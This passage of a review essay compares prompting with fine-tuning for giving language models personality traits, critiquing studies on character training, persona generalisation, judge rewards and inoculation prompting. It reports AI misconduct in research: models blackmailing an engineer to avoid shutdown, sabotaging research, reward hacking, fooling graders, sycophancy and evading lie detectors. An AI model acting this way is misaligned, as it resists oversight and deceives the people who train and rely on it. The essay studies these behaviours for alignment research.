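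Training and prompting can also push a model in opposite directions. Feeling training raised the share of "unclear" judgements in Llama 3.2 3B from 23.9% to 72.4%, while the Feeling prompt lowered it to 5.8% and the Thinking prompt to 3.3%. Perhaps any instruction to decide in a particular way, and to follow the required answer format exactly, makes a model more likely to give a definite judgement. If so, part of a prompt's effect is unrelated to the personality it names.

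### What an opposing prompt leaves of the training

Liu and colleagues also prompted the trained variants to show the opposite preference. If training had changed a disposition, some of its effect should survive that prompt. Almost none did on the questionnaire. The Feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B gave 82.6% Feeling answers without a prompt and 10.9% with a Thinking prompt, close to the original model's 8.7% with the same prompt.

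The results varied across tasks. The table shows how often each version made the choice named in the first column. The last column gives the effect of Feeling training in percentage points, first without the Thinking prompt and then with it given to both the original and the trained model.

| Choice and model | Original | Feeling training | Original with Thinking prompt | Feeling training with Thinking prompt | Effect of training, without and with the prompt |
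|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with fewer results, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.3% | 31.3% | 78.6% | 66.3% | −43.0, −12.3 |
| Machine with fewer results, Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | 3.4% | 49.4% | 35.6% | −17.5, −13.8 |
| Lottery with more variable payoffs, Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 69.7% | 22.9% | 24.4% | +15.2, +1.5 |
| "Unclear" for an indirect reply, Llama 3.2 3B | 23.9% | 72.4% | 3.3% | 33.2% | +48.5, +29.9 |
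| Asking for more about a film, Llama 3.2 3B | 21.0% | 74.8% | 10.1% | 56.3% | +53.8, +46.2 |

On the machine task in Llama 3.2 3B, training lowered the rate by 43 points, and a single instruction, the Thinking prompt, raised it again by 35. Liu and colleagues present this as an example of a trained preference that persists, which is true only of the 12.3-point difference between the two models under the same prompt. The prompt removed almost all of the training's effect on the lotteries, but most of the effect remained when the model responded to film recommendations.

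Overall, they report that the training effect was "retained" in 73.9% of 138 comparisons. A comparison counts as retained if the trained model, given the opposing prompt, still differs from the original, unprompted model in the same direction as it did without the prompt. This rule ignores the size of the effect and can mislead about its direction. Llama 3.1 8B on the machine task counts as "reversed" because the prompt pushed the trained model past the original one. But the same prompt pushed the original model even further, and with both models prompted, nearly four fifths of the training effect remained.

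The rule also counts a comparison as retained when training changed nothing. This applies to more than 20 of the 102 retained comparisons, including bargaining tasks in which every version of a model always made a counteroffer. Without all such comparisons, about two thirds were retained.

### Whether the trained change is the intended trait

The tables show that training changed the models' choices, but it is less clear that training made them more "Feeling". Deciding by personal values does not imply avoiding the gambling machine with fewer results, and Liu and colleagues describe these choices as behavioural measures without right answers.

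Some of the apparent changes in the model's decisions may be side effects of changes in its style. In one task, the model judged whether a speaker was committed to the truth of a statement. The Feeling variant of Llama 3.1 8B answered "uncertain" 96% of the time, compared with 79% for the original model. But only 77 of the variant's 1,009 replies gave just the required single word, compared with 580 of the original's, because the variant usually added an explanation. On the 75 questions where the original and both variants followed the format, the Feeling variant answered "uncertain" 37 times and the original 36 times. Liu and colleagues caution that this small subset doesn't show that the format caused the difference, but it does show that changes in style and judgment can be hard to separate.

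They also trained three of the models on the other Myers-Briggs dimensions. In all three, Introversion, Intuition and Perceiving each led to more "unclear" judgements and more requests for information than their opposites did. Feeling had also increased both. These are supposed to be separate dimensions of personality, so training may have made the models generally more tentative or talkative. The Dark Triad fine-tuning had similarly unspecific results.

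### Writing a character into the weights

The gap between the two methods seems to grow when developers train a whole character rather than one preference. Companies call this character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving, sycophantic and malicious ones.

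The method starts with a "constitution", a list of about ten statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a range of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. DPO then trains the small model to prefer these answers to its own, so much of what it learns is how another model responds to a prompt. Finally, the trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on those.

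Maiya and colleagues tested how well models kept a character when told to drop it, for example by an instruction to "respond in a natural, genuine way". They collected answers to 500 prompts with eight such instructions, and trained a classifier to recognise which of the 11 characters a reply matched. Models given a character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Characters produced by activation steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training was the most robust method on average.

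The design of this test favours training, because an instruction to stop role-playing contradicts a system prompt that assigns a role, while a fine-tuned model has no such prompt to abandon. The result does show that training changes the model's default behaviour, which is useful to a developer whose users may try to override the prompt. It doesn't show that the trained character would persist if the model were asked to play the opposite one, the kind of request that undid much of the training in Llama 3.2 3B.

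Another test gave the trained model a conversation in which the original model had already answered once in its ordinary voice and the user then asked for more. The trained model had to reply in character anyway. The classifier's F1 score was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. For models trained without the self-written data, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

The language model GLM 4.5 Air also judged the trained replies more coherent than prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. It had written the preferred answers used in training, so it may have favoured its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

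Nearly all of this evidence concerns the models' manner. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own voice. Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing manner more than content.

Their check on general abilities comes closer to a test of content. The malicious character's constitution encourages plausible but misleading advice, and this version of Llama scored 34.1% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, down from 45.9%. Its score on a science test fell from 59.2% to 41.9%. Its training data contained subtly wrong answers, so it had been trained to give them. The "flourishing" character is meant to tell hard truths, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 45.9% to 42.9% in Llama and from 54.7% to 47.9% in Qwen, and rose by only 0.6 points in Gemma. TruthfulQA measures knowledge as well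 as candour, but these results don't suggest that training this character makes a model more truthful.

### Follow-up studies of decisions and beliefs

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) extends the method to decisions about money and other resources. Character training made models substantially more cautious. Where it worked, they stayed cautious when the researchers presented the decisions differently. It worked much more readily in Gemma models than in Qwen models, although all of them easily followed the same constitution when it was in the prompt. A written character in the prompt can therefore change decisions without training, at least when it describes the kind of decision being made. Han's self-regulation prompt gave only trait keywords, which may be one reason it did not change risk-taking.

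For the Qwen models, the prompt worked and the change to the weights largely didn't, which is the opposite of what was expected. Training may fail because there was too little of it, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reports that the amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution.

Fine-tuning a model to speak as a character may leave much of the model unchanged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines whether such models also come to represent the character's claims as true in their activations. Fine-tuning often made models speak fluently in character but changed little of what they represented as true. In emergent misalignment, this representation changed well beyond the harmful topic of the training data. Open character training had an intermediate effect, with signs of a deeper change in the larger model. Two fine-tuned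 models can therefore sound equally convincing even if training changed their internal representations by different amounts.

Which layers are changed also matters. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares fine-tuning whole models with fine-tuning three consecutive layers at a time. When the researchers changed only early layers, an unsafe persona spread to other topics more strongly, relative to its strength on the training topic, than when they changed later layers. Some weight changes may therefore behave more like a prompt than others.

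### How much of the disagreement this explains

The difference between prompts and weight changes explains part of the dispute. SPACE reproduces, within single models, the pattern that made Han's prompts look superficial, in which a prompt can move questionnaire scores almost to their limit while choices change much less. Training changes choices more for each point the score moves. Sceptics who rely on evidence from prompts will therefore tend to underestimate how much fine-tuning changes behaviour.

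But some of the sceptical evidence comes from instruction tuning, which changes the weights. In Song's four pairs of models, it moved questionnaire answers and replies in unrelated directions. Prompts also produced some of the favourable evidence, changing choices in Zhou's forced-choice questions and in the decisions about risk. Whether a trait carries over into decisions seems to depend at least as much on the model and on what the prompt or training data describes as on whether the weights change.

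The evidence from SPACE is also narrow. Its models have 3 to 8 billion weights and those in the original study of character training have 4 to 8 billion, so the direct comparisons of prompting with training come only from small models. Han also tested prompts on far larger ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Liu and colleagues did not estimate how much their results would vary between training runs. The Myers-Briggs types also have a weak standing among personality psychologists, who mostly prefer continuous traits such as the Big Five. A shift towards "Feeling" is therefore less informative about honesty or agreeableness than a direct test would be.

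A fairer comparison would use the same description of a trait in the prompt and the training data, then adjust the strength of each until both raised the questionnaire score by the same amount. SPACE has no comparison at equal scores, because its prompts always raised the score much further than fine-tuning did. If the fine-tuned model still made more honest decisions than the prompted one at an equal score, the advantage would come from the change in weights.

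## Which training signals carry a trait into new tasks?

Fine-tuning on the same kind of data changed some models' choices a great deal and others' hardly at all, so changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a change in its behavior. The content of the training data may matter more. A developer who wants a more honest model can choose from at least five kinds of training signal, and the table gives an invented example of each.

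| Training signal | What one training example might contain |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers | The statement "I sometimes mislead people" and the answer "strongly disagree" |
| Text by people with the trait | A diary entry by someone who scored high on a test of honesty |
| Demonstrations of conduct | A reply that tells a customer the cheaper phone would suit her better |
| Principles with reasons | The same reply with an explanation of why she should be able to trust the advice, or a document about why the assistant is candid |
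| Reward from a judge | A reply that the model wrote itself, and the judge's mark for honesty |

Training signals differ in how much of the desired conduct they contain. Demonstrations are examples of it, while questionnaire answers only describe it. People can have a trait without describing it, so an honest person's diary may never mention honesty. A judge's score is a single number, and training on it rewards whatever features of a reply the judge favours.

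No study has trained copies of one model on all five signals and compared them on the same tasks. The existing comparisons favour examples of good conduct that come with reasons, but they cover few models, and the most important comparisons come from one company.

### Questionnaire answers and personal essays

The models that Lulla and colleagues trained only on questionnaire answers made more harmful choices in written scenarios, although their questionnaire scores rose more than their harmful choices did. Text by people who have a trait might be a richer signal, since it shows how they think and write. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, using 2,467 personal essays of about 770 words each, with every writer labelled high or low on each of the Big Five traits.

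The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to write essays that fit a given profile of the Big Five personality traits. The open models also went through preference training, in which the preferred essay in each pair came from a writer with the right profile. To test a model, the researchers named a profile, had the model write an essay in character, and then had it fill in a standard Big Five questionnaire with the essay still in the conversation.

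Fine-tuning reduced the spread of the answers by about 15% to 33% across three answer formats (numbers, phrases and letters). For GPT-3.5 with numbered answers, the spread fell from 1.80 to 1.23. Rajput and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are more reliable subjects for such tests. However, they calculated the spread over all 32 possible profiles, and a model that portrays 32 different people should give different answers for each. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models had begun to portray everyone in much the same way.

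The scores did not move reliably towards the target profiles. Rajput and colleagues report that results on single traits were about as good as in earlier studies. But no model matched all five traits for more than three of the 32 profiles, and guessing would match one on average. Gemma 7B before any fine-tuning was the only standard version of a model to match three. It matched two after fine-tuning on the essays and one after preference training. Adding half of the questionnaire to the training data, with suitable answers, didn't help.

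This test is harsh because a model that got each trait right 60% of the time, independently, would match only two or three profiles in full. The results are therefore compatible with a small gain on each trait. With 32 profiles, chance alone produces three or more matches about one time in 13, so the differences between versions mean very little.

The essays may contain too little information about their writers. One student wrote that they "had a blast" on a night out, and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 judged the student extraverted. But the student's label for extraversion was "low", and much of the essay was about parents who made going out difficult.

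Rajput and colleagues did not test the models' conduct or have anyone read their essays to check whether they sounded like the intended person. The test prompts also named the target traits, so the study measured how well a model portrays someone on request rather than what it does by default. A developer whose model starts to answer a questionnaire consistently after training could easily mistake this for a new personality, when the model may have learned only how to fill in the questionnaire.

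### From one topic to another

Demonstrations contain examples of the behavior, so researchers can count how often a model shows it on the topic it was trained on and on other topics. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues did this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, whose results on early and late layers are described above. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights: Llama 3, OLMo 3, Falcon Mamba and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Falcon Mamba has a different internal design from the other four.

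The researchers trained models on two personas. The unsafe persona gave dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a beginner on a skateboard to start with flights of stairs. The researchers then tested these models on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs, social life and whichever of the two training topics a model hadn't seen. The sycophantic persona endorsed users' bad ideas about law or medicine. When one user thought a company should respond to a legal threat by sending the other side all its confidential information, the training reply told him he was absolutely right. The researchers tested these models on finance, security, sports and the training topic a model hadn't seen. A language model judged whether each reply showed the persona, and a model's rate on a topic is the share of its replies that did.

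Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the researchers put them on a different scale. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 98% becomes about 2 and 16% becomes −1. On this scale, the results for each pair of topics lay close to a straight line:

probit(rate in new topic) = a + b × probit(rate in trained topic)

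The intercept a determines how often the persona appears on the new topic when it appears in half of the model's replies on the trained topic. The slope b is how much the persona's frequency on the new topic changes for each step in its frequency on the trained topic.

For each pair of topics, the researchers pooled all five models and many training runs. In the 14 pairs of their main analysis, ten for unsafe advice and four for sycophancy, the line explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). Changing the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), the length of training, or the weight decay (which keeps weights from growing large) moved a model along the line. Gentler settings reduced the bad advice a model gave about home repairs, but mainly because it had also learned less of the bad medical advice.

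The line is less accurate for a model that the researchers left out of the fit. When they fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. Typical errors were about 10 percentage points for both. OLMo 3 was the clearest exception, with a slope of 0.16 for medical advice after training on extreme sports, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

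The choice of layers did change the slope. With medical advice as the trained topic and home repairs as the new one, the slope was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 90% of medical questions, which is 1.28 on the probit scale, and suppose the intercept is −0.5 in both cases. The intercept is an assumption for the sake of the example. The predicted rates for home repairs are then:

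First three layers: −0.5 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.31, which is a rate of 62%

Last three layers: −0.5 + 0.37 × 1.28 = −0.03, which is a rate of 49%

If the model gave unsafe replies to only half of the medical questions, both lines would predict 31%, so the slope matters mostly once a model has learned the trait well. The actual runs show the same pattern. The researchers matched early-layer and late-layer runs whose rates on the trained topic were within two points of each other. Across all the matched runs, the late-layer models' rate on new topics was lower by a median of only 2 points. When both runs had learned the persona to a rate of at least 50%, the median difference was 28 points.

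Late layers gave a lower slope for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of topics. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the rate in a new topic was close to the rate in the trained one whatever the researchers did. They suggest that sycophancy spreads more easily. A developer therefore can't assume that a technique confining one trait to its training topic will confine another. Prompts used during training can also limit the spread.

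The size of these effects depends heavily on the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues rescored about 547,000 replies with the method from the original work on emergent misalignment. Their own judge had classified 25% of the replies as unsafe, while the second method classified 4% as misaligned. With their own judge, training on bad medical advice instead of good raised the rate of unsafe advice on home repairs by 34 to 96 percentage points, compared with at most 10 with the second method. Both methods produced the straight line, with similar slopes, so the finding about how trained and new topics relate is more reliable than any particular rate.

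The study compares a model's advice on one subject with its advice on another. It includes no questionnaire, so it doesn't show whether a trait score would have risen too. The new tasks differed only in subject, since all of them asked for advice in a chat. Both personas are undesirable, and nobody has checked whether honesty or kindness would carry over in a similar way. Joshi and colleagues (2024), cited by Mukherjee and colleagues, give some reason for optimism. They found that fine-tuning on truthful answers improved a model's accuracy on questions outside the training topic.

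### Other traits that change along with the trained one

Training on demonstrations of one trait can also change others. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reported that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects for many traits at once in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*.

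Researchers started with 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which describes the character and priorities the company wants the model to have. They trained four models on one value at a time, using either 4,000 pairs of replies from public preference data or newly generated replies that expressed the value. There was enough public data for 49 of the values. They then tested the models on 11,188 written scenarios, in each of which two values support different actions.

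Their measure is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the training used up. Suppose a model acts on patience in 60% of the relevant scenarios, and after training on honesty it does so in 80%. The effect of honesty training on patience is then

(0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5

The training reliably strengthened the intended value, but similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). The best predictor was similarity between the model's activations while it acted on each value, which had a correlation of 0.45 with the side effects. Any similarity measure predicts that training on honesty affects patience as much as training on patience affects honesty. The actual effects differ slightly, so even a perfect similarity measure would have reached a correlation of only 0.89. The best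 predictor reached about half of that.

A developer who trains a model on "honesty" therefore can't tell from the definition what else will change, because the training examples matter more than the label. Testing only the intended trait can also miss these changes, since a model could improve on honesty and get worse on something the test doesn't cover. This evidence comes from choices in written dilemmas, though, and side effects in ordinary work could be smaller or larger.

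### Examples with and without reasons

A trait taught through demonstrations can also fail to carry over to a different kind of task. Anthropic had this problem while training its Claude 4 models. In invented scenarios where a model worked on its own inside a company, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the training on good behaviour, most of which had consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model acting on its own.

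Researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data to see which would reduce the misconduct. The table gives the average misconduct rate across the three kinds of scenario.

| Additional training data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its ethical obligations | about 3% |
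| 85 million tokens of the same | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The assistant turned down the unethical option in all of the scenario data, and only its explanations were meant to differ. To get better explanations, the researchers gave the model that wrote the replies extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and be open about its uncertainty, then removed those instructions before training. Replies written without them often did the assigned work and never mentioned the unethical option. A model can imitate such replies without learning anything about why blackmail is wrong.

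The researchers found that some of the improvement was specific to the test, which these scenarios were built to resemble. Training on them did not reduce misconduct in a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. A model can evidently learn responses specific to a test even when the test measures actions rather than questionnaire answers.

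The advice data looks nothing like the test, since the user has the dilemma, the assistant only gives an opinion, and there are no tools to misuse. Yet training on it reduced misconduct in the scenarios as much as training on 28 times as much scenario data, and the resulting model also had the best overall result in an older version of the audit. This is the strongest case here of a trained trait that carried over to a different kind of task. The quantity of text doesn't explain this, because 3 million tokens is only a little more than the 1.9 million words of essays that failed to give Rajput's models a personality. The models and measures in the two studies differ too much to conclude more than that.

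It is less certain that the reasons caused the improvement. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The rewriting probably made the replies more thoughtful, but it may also have made them clearer, more accurate or more consistent with one another.

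de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the same idea on a habit simple enough to isolate. They trained Qwen 3 4B to put its final answer in a box, using only mathematics problems, and then asked it for things like gift ideas and technical instructions. The model trained on examples alone boxed 10.3% of these answers. When each training reply also stated "I always put my final answer in" a box, the rate rose to 94.5%. It was just as high (97.4%) when the training skipped the boxed answers themselves and so taught only the rest of the reply.

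The sentence is less a reason than a general statement by the model about its own behaviour. It resembles a questionnaire answer, except that it appears next to the behaviour it describes. One explanation for its effect is that the model tends to act consistently with what it has just written, and starting the model's reply with the sentence does make boxing more likely. The habit also spread well when the sentence's position in the reply varied. But a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", produced a rate of 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why. Other filler sentences gave rates from 21.5% upwards. So some of the benefit that people attribute to reasons may come from almost any change that makes the training replies less uniform or less obviously about one subject.

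The researchers also tried two richer traits with a slightly newer model, Qwen 3.5 4B. To train concern for animals, they used advice about food, pets and pests. One set of replies gave the animals' suffering as a reason, while another gave the same practical recommendations for ordinary reasons such as convenience. On 200 new prompts, the models trained with the animal-centred reasons expressed more concern for animals, but they didn't bring up the subject when asked about programming. However, the judge scored *expressed* concern, which the second set of training replies mostly lacked, so the gap partly reflects wording the models had practised. Training a model to defend its own continued operation gave a similar result, and the effect was strongest when the training replies stated the motive most explicitly.

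### Documents and stories about the assistant

A model can also learn principles from text that isn't a conversation. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on generated documents about Claude's constitution and on short stories in which AI characters behave well. None of the stories was written to address blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Together, the documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the earlier table because these experimental models had gone through much less of the usual training.

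Kutasov and colleagues think stories help because a narrator can describe why a character acts as it does. On the persona view, the stories change how the model predicts AI characters in general will behave, including the assistant. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories matters, and they allow that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might work as well.

Each document was also converted into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant gives the same information. Models trained on these chats knew the constitution less well and invented more details about it than models trained on the documents. On open-ended questions about values, the models trained on documents did only slightly better. A possible reason for the gap in knowledge is that models pick up facts mainly from documents during pre-training, so a chat may teach the assistant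 to talk confidently about its values without teaching it what they are. If that is right, training a model to answer questions about its character is a poor way to teach it that character.

Among the models trained on documents, those that scored higher on knowledge of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. This is one of the few cases in which trained models' statements about their values correlate with their behavior. Much of the correlation may come from the amount of training text, because models trained on more documents would be expected to improve on all three measures. It could be much weaker among models trained on equal amounts of text.

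Self-descriptions were still hard to interpret after the training, because models gave different answers depending on whether the question asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The difference persisted in the finished Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model doesn't fully identify with the character it has learned about. A questionnaire that asks only about "you" could therefore underestimate or overestimate the trait, depending on which answer is closer to how the model behaves. Maiya and colleagues avoided this problem in their character training by inferring traits from the preferences their models revealed instead of from self-reports.

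All of these results come from one company's tests of its own models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results, and the experiments with small models are too simple to count as a replication.

### Reward from a judge

A judge's score shows the model only how good its own reply was. This makes reward flexible, since a judge can score any reply on any task, but the model learns whatever raises the score, including behaviors the developer never thought to exclude.

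A judge can reward agreement between what a model says about itself and what it does. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), the model reports the principles that govern its replies and earns a reward when its replies to users' requests fit those principles. The researchers trained the model's reports, its behaviour, or both. Agreement increased in all three cases, even for principles and kinds of request absent from the training data.

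Training a model to make its self-descriptions match its conduct directly addresses the gap between them. It needn't improve the conduct, because a model that says it refuses every request and then does so is consistent. Training only the self-descriptions would make the model's questionnaire answers more accurate without changing its behavior. The gain on new principles is also measured with the same reward used in training, so if the judge scores vague principles too generously, for example, that gain would be inflated as well.

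A judge can also pass on more than the trait it is supposed to score. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judges are models whose instructions include a sentence stating a preference, such as one between elephants and tigers. The trained model can acquire the preference even when the judge scores only unrelated material such as numbers. To find out which part of the score was responsible, the researchers scored every output with two judges that had different preferences, and trained on

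r = c + αs

where c is the average of the two scores, s is half the difference between them and α is a number that the researchers chose. With α set to 0, the model still learned the format of the task from the shared part of the score, but no preference passed to it. The part that carried the preference made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward. In two tests, the judge's ranking of the outputs was enough to pass it on, without the exact scores.

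The effect is fragile. In one case, it disappeared when the researchers reworded the preference. Still, a developer who uses a judge to reward honesty would be unlikely to notice such a small influence by reading the scores. Averaging two judges (α = 0) removes only the preferences on which they differ. If both judges give apologetic replies higher scores, those replies will also have higher average scores.

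*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training against a lie detector produced honesty in some setups and evasion in others.

In the cases so far, gaming raised the score without changing conduct, but it can also make conduct worse. In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task well. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that when a model learned to do this in the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for real products, it also misbehaved well beyond the original tasks. Mukherjee and colleagues also cite a study by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which exploiting the scoring of harmless tasks had a similar effect.

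The persona view may explain this. In the text a model has read, people who exploit loopholes probably cheat in other ways too. Each rewarded exploit would then be an example of dishonesty, whatever trait the judge was meant to reward.

This changes how to read S = D + R, where the score (S) is the sum of the disposition (D) and test-specific responding (R). Suppose a judge's honesty score for a model rises by 2 points because the model has learned to sound frank, while practice at fooling the judge lowers the model's actual honesty by 0.3 points. Test-specific responding has then risen by 2.3 points, more than the whole gain. A developer who suspects that part of a gain is inflated can't assume that the inflated part is harmless. Better examples wouldn't necessarily prevent the damage either. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit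 rewards when its training tasks encourage it.

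## Does the trained trait hold outside the setting of training and testing?

A trait trained on medical advice can spread to home repairs and still depend on something that all the training examples share, such as the system prompt. A model trained to be candid under one system prompt may be candid only under that prompt. A trait can also spread beyond the prompt it was trained under. In 2026, OpenAI described how it had rewarded a model for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona prompt, after which its chatbot mentioned goblins in conversations where they didn't belong.

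### The training prompt and the default persona

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why some trained behaviours appear mainly under the training prompt while others spread. In this account, a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when no system prompt assigns another role. Other prompts evoke "local" personas, but the default still influences what the model does under them. If the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, training changes the default and the new behaviour appears everywhere. If it evokes a character far from the default, training mostly changes that character.

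To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about mathematics, confirming whatever answer a user proposes, and reward hacking. For each behaviour they trained a separate copy under each of 15 system prompts, which makes 120 models. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to an amnesiac and a string of random characters. They then measured how closely each behaviour stayed with its prompt:

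narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

None of the other prompts ask for the behaviour. In one set of runs, models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of replies under the training prompt and 0.4% under the others, so the narrowness (the difference between the two rates) was about 63 points.

Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt, averaged the activations in the middle layers, and compared the result with the average under no system prompt. Prompts further from the default produced narrower behaviour. The average correlation across the four behaviours was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance left about half of the variation unexplained in Qwen and about two thirds in Llama. They say the distance predicts only which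 prompts will confine a behaviour more than others.

A correlation could have other causes, so they also changed the distance on purpose. They took a prompt that describes a playful mentor and trained the model to answer 8,000 web texts with this prompt as it would with no system prompt. Then they trained the target behaviour under the mentor prompt. The table shows the distance after the first training step and the narrowness of three behaviours. The last row is a control in which the first step used two unrelated characters.

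| Preparation | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor prompt matched to the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor prompt matched to an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Two unrelated characters matched | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

The results for sycophancy and reward hacking match the theory's prediction. The goblin result fits less well, because the distance shrank by 94% while most of the narrowness remained. Narrowness can also change for other reasons. The control barely changed the distance, yet sycophancy became 9 points less narrow and reward hacking became 7.5 points narrower. The falls of about 20 points in the second row are larger than these changes.

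Earlier training under the default prompt had a similar effect. After a model had learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, the narrowness of sycophancy trained later under other prompts fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Zhao and colleagues report even larger drops when both rounds of training taught the same behaviour, but these are less informative because the first round alone had already produced goblins in 46.4% of replies under other prompts.

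If the theory holds for traits such as honesty, a developer who wants a model to be candid everywhere should train candour under a plain system prompt or none, rather than one that describes an unusually upright character. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used small models, the four behaviours were quirks and faults, and every context was a fixed system prompt. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the same relationship holds when the context is implicit, such as in a user's framing or a shared document.

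Another of their experiments is relevant to the view that training takes the easiest route to a higher score. They trained Qwen to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" while penalising any change in what it would have written with no system prompt. It then mentioned goblins in 61.0% of replies under the training prompt and 4.5% under other prompts, compared with 56.0% and 39.4% without the penalty. So the model could learn the behaviour just as well without spreading it widely to other prompts. It still spread widely when there was no penalty, which suggests that the broad change was easier to learn here. Applying this kind of penalty when training on an honesty test would produce a model that is honest on the test and unchanged elsewhere.

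### Naming an unwanted trait in the training prompt

Developers can also use the link between prompt and behaviour to keep out a trait they don't want. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then removes the instruction when people use the model. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model normally learns both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals, once the instruction was removed. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. Using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training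 prevented almost all of the emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets, including insecure code, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Training changes the weights more when the model assigns the training text a low probability. If the training text is in Spanish and nothing in the prompt calls for Spanish, the weights have to change until Spanish is likelier in general. If the prompt includes an instruction to write in Spanish, Spanish is already likely, so training tends to change the model's writing less in other settings. Tan and colleagues support this with an ablation in which only instructions that described the trait reduced its spread to other settings. A very similar instruction that left the trait out did not.

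Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method on problems closer to what developers face. They fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that all hard-coded the answer to pass the visible test case. The finished model wrote more correct programs than it had before training with two of the four instructions, including one asking for code that works only on the given test. Instructions that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better during it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. But small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

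Inoculation prompting worked less well in at least one test with reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on programming problems whose grader the model could fool. The model fooled the grader in 42% to 55% of its solutions after ordinary training, depending on the prompt, and in 23% to 45% after training with an inoculation prompt. Their own method, which penalizes changes to the default persona, cut the rate to 0.2% or less and kept the gains in accuracy. They were comparing their method with a rival on one small model, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

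### How the same effect confines a wanted trait

This mechanism applies to good traits as well as bad ones. Suppose a developer collects honest replies and trains a model on them under the prompt "You are always completely honest". The replies are already probable under that prompt, so training should do little to make the model more honest without it. If the honesty test uses the same prompt, the score rises, but the model treats customers about the same as before.

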